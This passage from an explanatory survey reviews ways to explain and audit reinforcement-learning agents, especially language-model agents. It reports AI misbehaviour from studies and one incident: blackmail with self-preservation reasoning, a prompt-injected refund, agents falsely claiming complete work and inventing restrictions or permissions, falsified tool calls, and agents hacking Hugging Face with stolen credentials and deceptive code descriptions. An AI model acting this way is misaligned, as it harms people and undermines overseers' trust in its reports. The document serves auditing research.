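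But the program looks only for capabilities suggested by its recorded traces, so it has the same coverage problem as a summary. Verma and colleagues prove that, as the number of random traces approaches infinity, it will find every capability the user's terms can express, provided each has some chance of appearing in the traces. The proof also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result and that nothing in the environment is hidden from the agent.

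The choice of terms matters just as much. In all four games, some actions work only when the player is facing the correct direction, but none of the supplied terms described which way the player faced. If an agent failed only when it faced left, the description couldn't include that condition.

The 2023 method from Verma and colleagues, which produced the café robot's probabilities, extends the approach to environments where the same action can have different results. They report that it learns more accurate models from fewer samples than earlier methods, and that these models need few further examples to work in larger environments. Estimating each probability precisely still takes many runs, as with the success counts.

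More recently, Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that querying a sufficiently general and nearly optimal agent is enough to reconstruct its environment approximately, even if the agent acts partly at random and can't see everything. However, the queries recover a model of the environment, not a list of the agent's weaknesses, and the theorem doesn't cover agents that are far from optimal, which are most likely to have serious weaknesses.

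## Do these methods work for language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning?

A language-model agent works by writing text. It reasons in words and can call tools, such as a web search or a file editor, and each tool's output is added to the text that the model reads next. The model chooses each *token*, a word or piece of a word, from a list of many thousands. Developers often train these agents by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding correct answers to maths problems.

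For a language-model agent, the policy is the model, and the state is the whole transcript so far. An action is the next token or, on a larger scale, the next sentence or tool call. No published study appears to have applied HIGHLIGHTS or interestingness analysis to this kind of agent. Whether either method could work depends on the data it needs.

### What the older methods would need

Success counts require the agent to reach the same state repeatedly, but a language model's state is its transcript so far, and changing one word makes a new state. The reasoning traces in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) averaged 4,208 tokens, so the model would visit almost every state only once, as happens when states are camera images.

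HIGHLIGHTS needs a Q-value for every action. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, describe two common training methods, and neither provides one. PPO trains a value network, but this estimates the value of a state, not of each possible next token. GRPO has no value network. The model answers the same question several times, and the program scores each answer against the group:

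Score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one answer in four is correct, it scores 1.73 and the others score −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same score, so training produces no estimate of which sentence made the answer right or wrong. HIGHLIGHTS would be a poor fit even with Q-values, because its importance score works badly when there are many possible actions.

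| Method | Data it needs | Availability for a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success counts | Many visits to the same state | Not in the record, but researchers can restart the model from a copied transcript |
| HIGHLIGHTS | A Q-value for every action | Usually missing |
| Value, Goal conduciveness, Incongruity | State values | Only if training included a value network and the developer kept it |
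| Confidence and other entropy scores | The probability of each action | Available to anyone who runs the model, but not always to customers |
| Rare and frequent situations | A way to recognise the same situation | Needs another program to group similar passages |

Restarting is easier with text than with a robot, because a researcher can copy the transcript up to any sentence and have the frozen model continue from there 100 times. This requires the raw reasoning, which some companies withhold. According to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), DeepSeek showed the raw reasoning of its R1 model to all users, while Anthropic provided Claude Opus 4's to programmers but showed only a summary in its app.

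### Finding the sentences that change the answer

Bogdan and colleagues used restarts to measure the importance of each sentence in a model's reasoning. They worked with a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 and followed these steps:

1. They cut the trace just before a sentence, let the model continue 100 times and recorded the final answers.
2. They did the same from just after the sentence.
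3. They discarded continuations from the first set that began with a sentence of similar meaning.
4. They compared the two sets of answers using the *KL divergence*, which is 0 if the sets have the same mix of answers and grows as they differ.

If 40% of continuations reach the correct answer from just before a sentence and 85% from just after it, the sentence raises the chance of success by 45 percentage points. When the only reward is 1 for a correct answer and there is no discounting, 0.40 is the state value before the sentence and 0.85 is the Q-value of writing it. HIGHLIGHTS would compare the sentence with the worst alternative, but resampling compares it with what the model would normally write and uses measured outcomes instead of the agent's own estimates.

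The third step can change the result a lot. Suppose that in 40 of the 100 continuations that start before the sentence, the model writes a similar sentence again, and 34 of those (85%) succeed. Only 6 of the other 60 succeed, so the chance of success without the sentence is 10%, rather than the 40% across all 100. If answers are classed only as right or wrong, the KL divergence rises from 0.53 to 1.40.

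With 100 continuations on each side, the 45-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points, so a 5-point gap could easily be chance. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so some sentences will seem to matter just by chance.

One problem was to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model first calculated 20, using four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits. The correct answer is 19, because the first of those 20 digits is a zero and isn't needed. The model's chance of success fell steadily until sentence 13, a plan to convert the number to decimal, and then jumped. Some earlier studies measured importance by interrupting the model and making it answer at once. This method misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model hasn't yet done the conversion.

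Across 20 traces, sentences stating a plan or expressing doubt affected the answer more than sentences recalling a fact or doing a calculation. A calculation may be essential and still score low, because once the model has a plan it will nearly always do the calculation. The researchers checked their results by blocking the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measuring the effect on later ones. The two measures of how sentences affect each other correlated only weakly (0.20 on average), although the correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces.

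The main experiments covered ten maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. If a model always solves a problem, every sentence scores zero, just as every action came to look alike for the trained robot in room 0. The method also takes a lot of computation, since a trace of 144 sentences can need 14,400 continuations.

### Whether a stated reason had any effect

Resampling can also test the reasons a model gives for its actions. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) studied a scenario in which models threaten to expose a man's affair and sometimes write that their own survival comes first. The study took 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models and resampled every sentence 100 times.

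When a sentence is removed, a model may write the same idea a few lines later. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared, and compared outcomes only in those continuations. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, sooner than any other kind, and removing them hardly changed the outcome (a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Removing sentences about planning the blackmail had more effect.

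The method itself partly produces the result for plans. A model normally writes a plan before carrying it out, so continuations without a blackmail plan will seldom end in blackmail. The same bias would raise the score for self-preservation, so its low score is more convincing. People who read these traces would probably have taken self-preservation as the motive.

The test covers only what the model wrote. In another experiment, the researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and collected 40 traces in which it followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied growing portions of each trace into a prompt without the hint. The model's chance of giving the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. A ranking of the most important sentences could therefore miss an influence spread over the whole trace.

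### Uncertain words

Measuring entropy takes much less computation than measuring the effect of a sentence, because it needs only the probabilities the model has already calculated. Wang and colleagues measured it for more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated while solving competition maths problems. Over half had an entropy below 0.01, meaning the model gave nearly all the probability to one token. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, which is slightly less than the 0.693 of an even choice between two tokens.

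The most uncertain tokens were often words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", which can change the direction of the reasoning. Wang and colleagues call them forking tokens. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on only the most uncertain 20% of tokens, it did about as well as when trained on all of them. A 32-billion-parameter model did better with the 20% than with all tokens, by 7.71 and 11.04 points on problems from two years of the AIME, an American maths competition. Training on the other 80% made results much worse. This is good evidence that the uncertain tokens matter for learning, but it doesn't show that any particular one decided an answer.

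Huang and colleagues trained their agents to act randomly where the choice didn't matter, so they treated low entropy as the sign of a critical state, whereas Wang and colleagues' forking tokens have high entropy. But a language model's uncertainty comes mostly from the text it learned to imitate before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues found that nearly 87% of the most uncertain positions after reinforcement learning were the same as in the original model.

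Much of the uncertainty is only about wording. A model split evenly between "so" and "thus" has an entropy of 0.693, even though the choice may not affect the answer. Entropy is only 0.056 when the model is 99% sure of a wrong digit, which may make the answer wrong. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives "company" and "company's" as a real example of a harmless choice with high entropy, and proposes testing uncertain tokens by replacing them and letting the model continue.

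In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most of the tokens used to plan the reasoning had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were used for planning. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) reports a more direct test, on models trained to imitate a stronger one. Researchers identified tokens that the models could not reason without, and found almost no correlation between a token's entropy and the effect of removing it (absolute value below 0.07). Entropy may help narrow down where to resample, but a summary of the most uncertain moments would include many arbitrary word choices.

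### Replaying a tool call

When an agent uses tools, the step that appears to have caused a failure may only carry out an earlier decision. In an example from *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), a customer-service agent receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it and then issues the refund. The last step is not to blame, because the agent had already made the decision. The paper's method changes one step, replays the rest and checks whether the outcome changes. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a similar search for replacement steps that turn a failure into a success.

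A single replay is weak evidence of what a change does. If the agent succeeds 40% of the time from that point without the change, one success with it could be luck. Replaying also requires restoring the tools to their earlier state, which is easy for a simulated shop but impossible once an email has gone out.

Comparing the two runs step by step is also difficult. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed a web agent's first choice of action and let it continue. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and changed runs in only 28% of pairs, and the pages it was on were already quite different. Researchers can still compare final outcomes, but not the agent's actions at, say, step 5 of each run.

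Asking a language model to find the faulty step by reading the log takes less computation but is unreliable. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tried this on failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for identifying the decisive step was right 14.2% of the time.

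### Searching thousands of transcripts

The closest counterpart to a policy summary is a tool that uses a language model to read transcripts and report what it finds. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents one such tool, from the research organisation Transluce. A user might ask Docent whether an agent tried to open files that don't exist. A model answers the question for each transcript separately, and a second step groups the answers, for instance by cause (Transluce, *Analysis Plans*). Inspect Scout, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly runs "scanners" over thousands of transcripts to find refusals or signs that a model knows it is being tested.

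The criteria are much more flexible than visit counts or value peaks, because users can describe in words what they want to find. But as with the query system for the simulated car, users have to suspect a problem before they can ask a specific question about it. Docent can also suggest observations without being asked a specific question, much as SySLLM describes game-playing agents in *From Actions to Words*.

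Transluce gives an example on a recruitment page, 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Docent helped trace the drop to time-outs, which affected 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older one's. Anyone can check this explanation by counting time-outs. Transluce concludes that the drop didn't come from performance, but being too slow to finish in time is still a limitation under the test's conditions.

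### What automated readers miss and invent

Most of the evidence on errors comes from language models that grade transcripts, not from tools that summarise them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared a grader with people who read every transcript from an agent that takes food orders. In one batch, the grader caught two of the nine recurring problems that people found. In another, it flagged nothing, while people confirmed 23 defects. It could spot errors visible in a single message, such as a reply in the wrong language, but missed errors it could find only by following the whole conversation, such as a wrong shopping basket.

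*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports a similar pattern for coding agents. On a sample of 200 cases, graders agreed well with people about simple matters such as which files an agent had read. They struggled to judge whether it had followed its instructions, because this required tracking every action through a long log. Policy summaries are supposed to describe this kind of behaviour over a whole episode.

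A tool that relies on the agent's own account can repeat any errors in it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended with a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims of success with records of what had changed in the environment. For the same amount of human checking, its purpose-built detectors found four to eight times as many false claims as the best language-model grader.

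Agents also sometimes invent restrictions and permissions when they summarise their own work. An agent that runs out of room for its transcript may write a summary and continue from that. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found that 1.2% to 2.4% of such summaries contained restrictions that the record contradicted, and 0.1% to 1.3% contained invented permissions. Two AI readers confirmed the cases, but they read only summaries that a rule-based program had flagged, so the true rates may be higher.

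People may do better with a well-organised view of the original text. *ReTrace* (2025) linked a visual overview to the model's exact words, so users could check a description against the passage it came from. Users summarised the model's strategy better with this overview than with the raw trace.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to reconstruct what the agents did. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had left for one another and about 1,300 transcripts that included raw reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the investigators had only six days on site, so they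 relied heavily on agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material.

The choice of transcripts mattered, as it does in a policy summary. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. These transcripts can show how agents attacked, but not how many others used the message board without attacking. OpenAI later added transcripts from a broader search for any agent that had used the board.

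To check how complete this larger set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Some transcripts had gaps, so they estimated that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of that activity. At least 7% of transcripts contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately falsified, although the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot.

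One AI reader missed a large amount of data when it prepared an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description, but the AI reader's account didn't make the deception clear. The investigators checked what they could of the readers' analysis by hand, but it ran to well over a thousand pages. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

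With records on this scale, Wijk and colleagues could establish the order of the main events, who had messaged whom and what reasons the agents wrote down. They could trace many of these findings to a particular message or action. It is harder to establish whether the written reasons caused the behaviour, and the investigators couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents, so they couldn't resample its reasoning. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.
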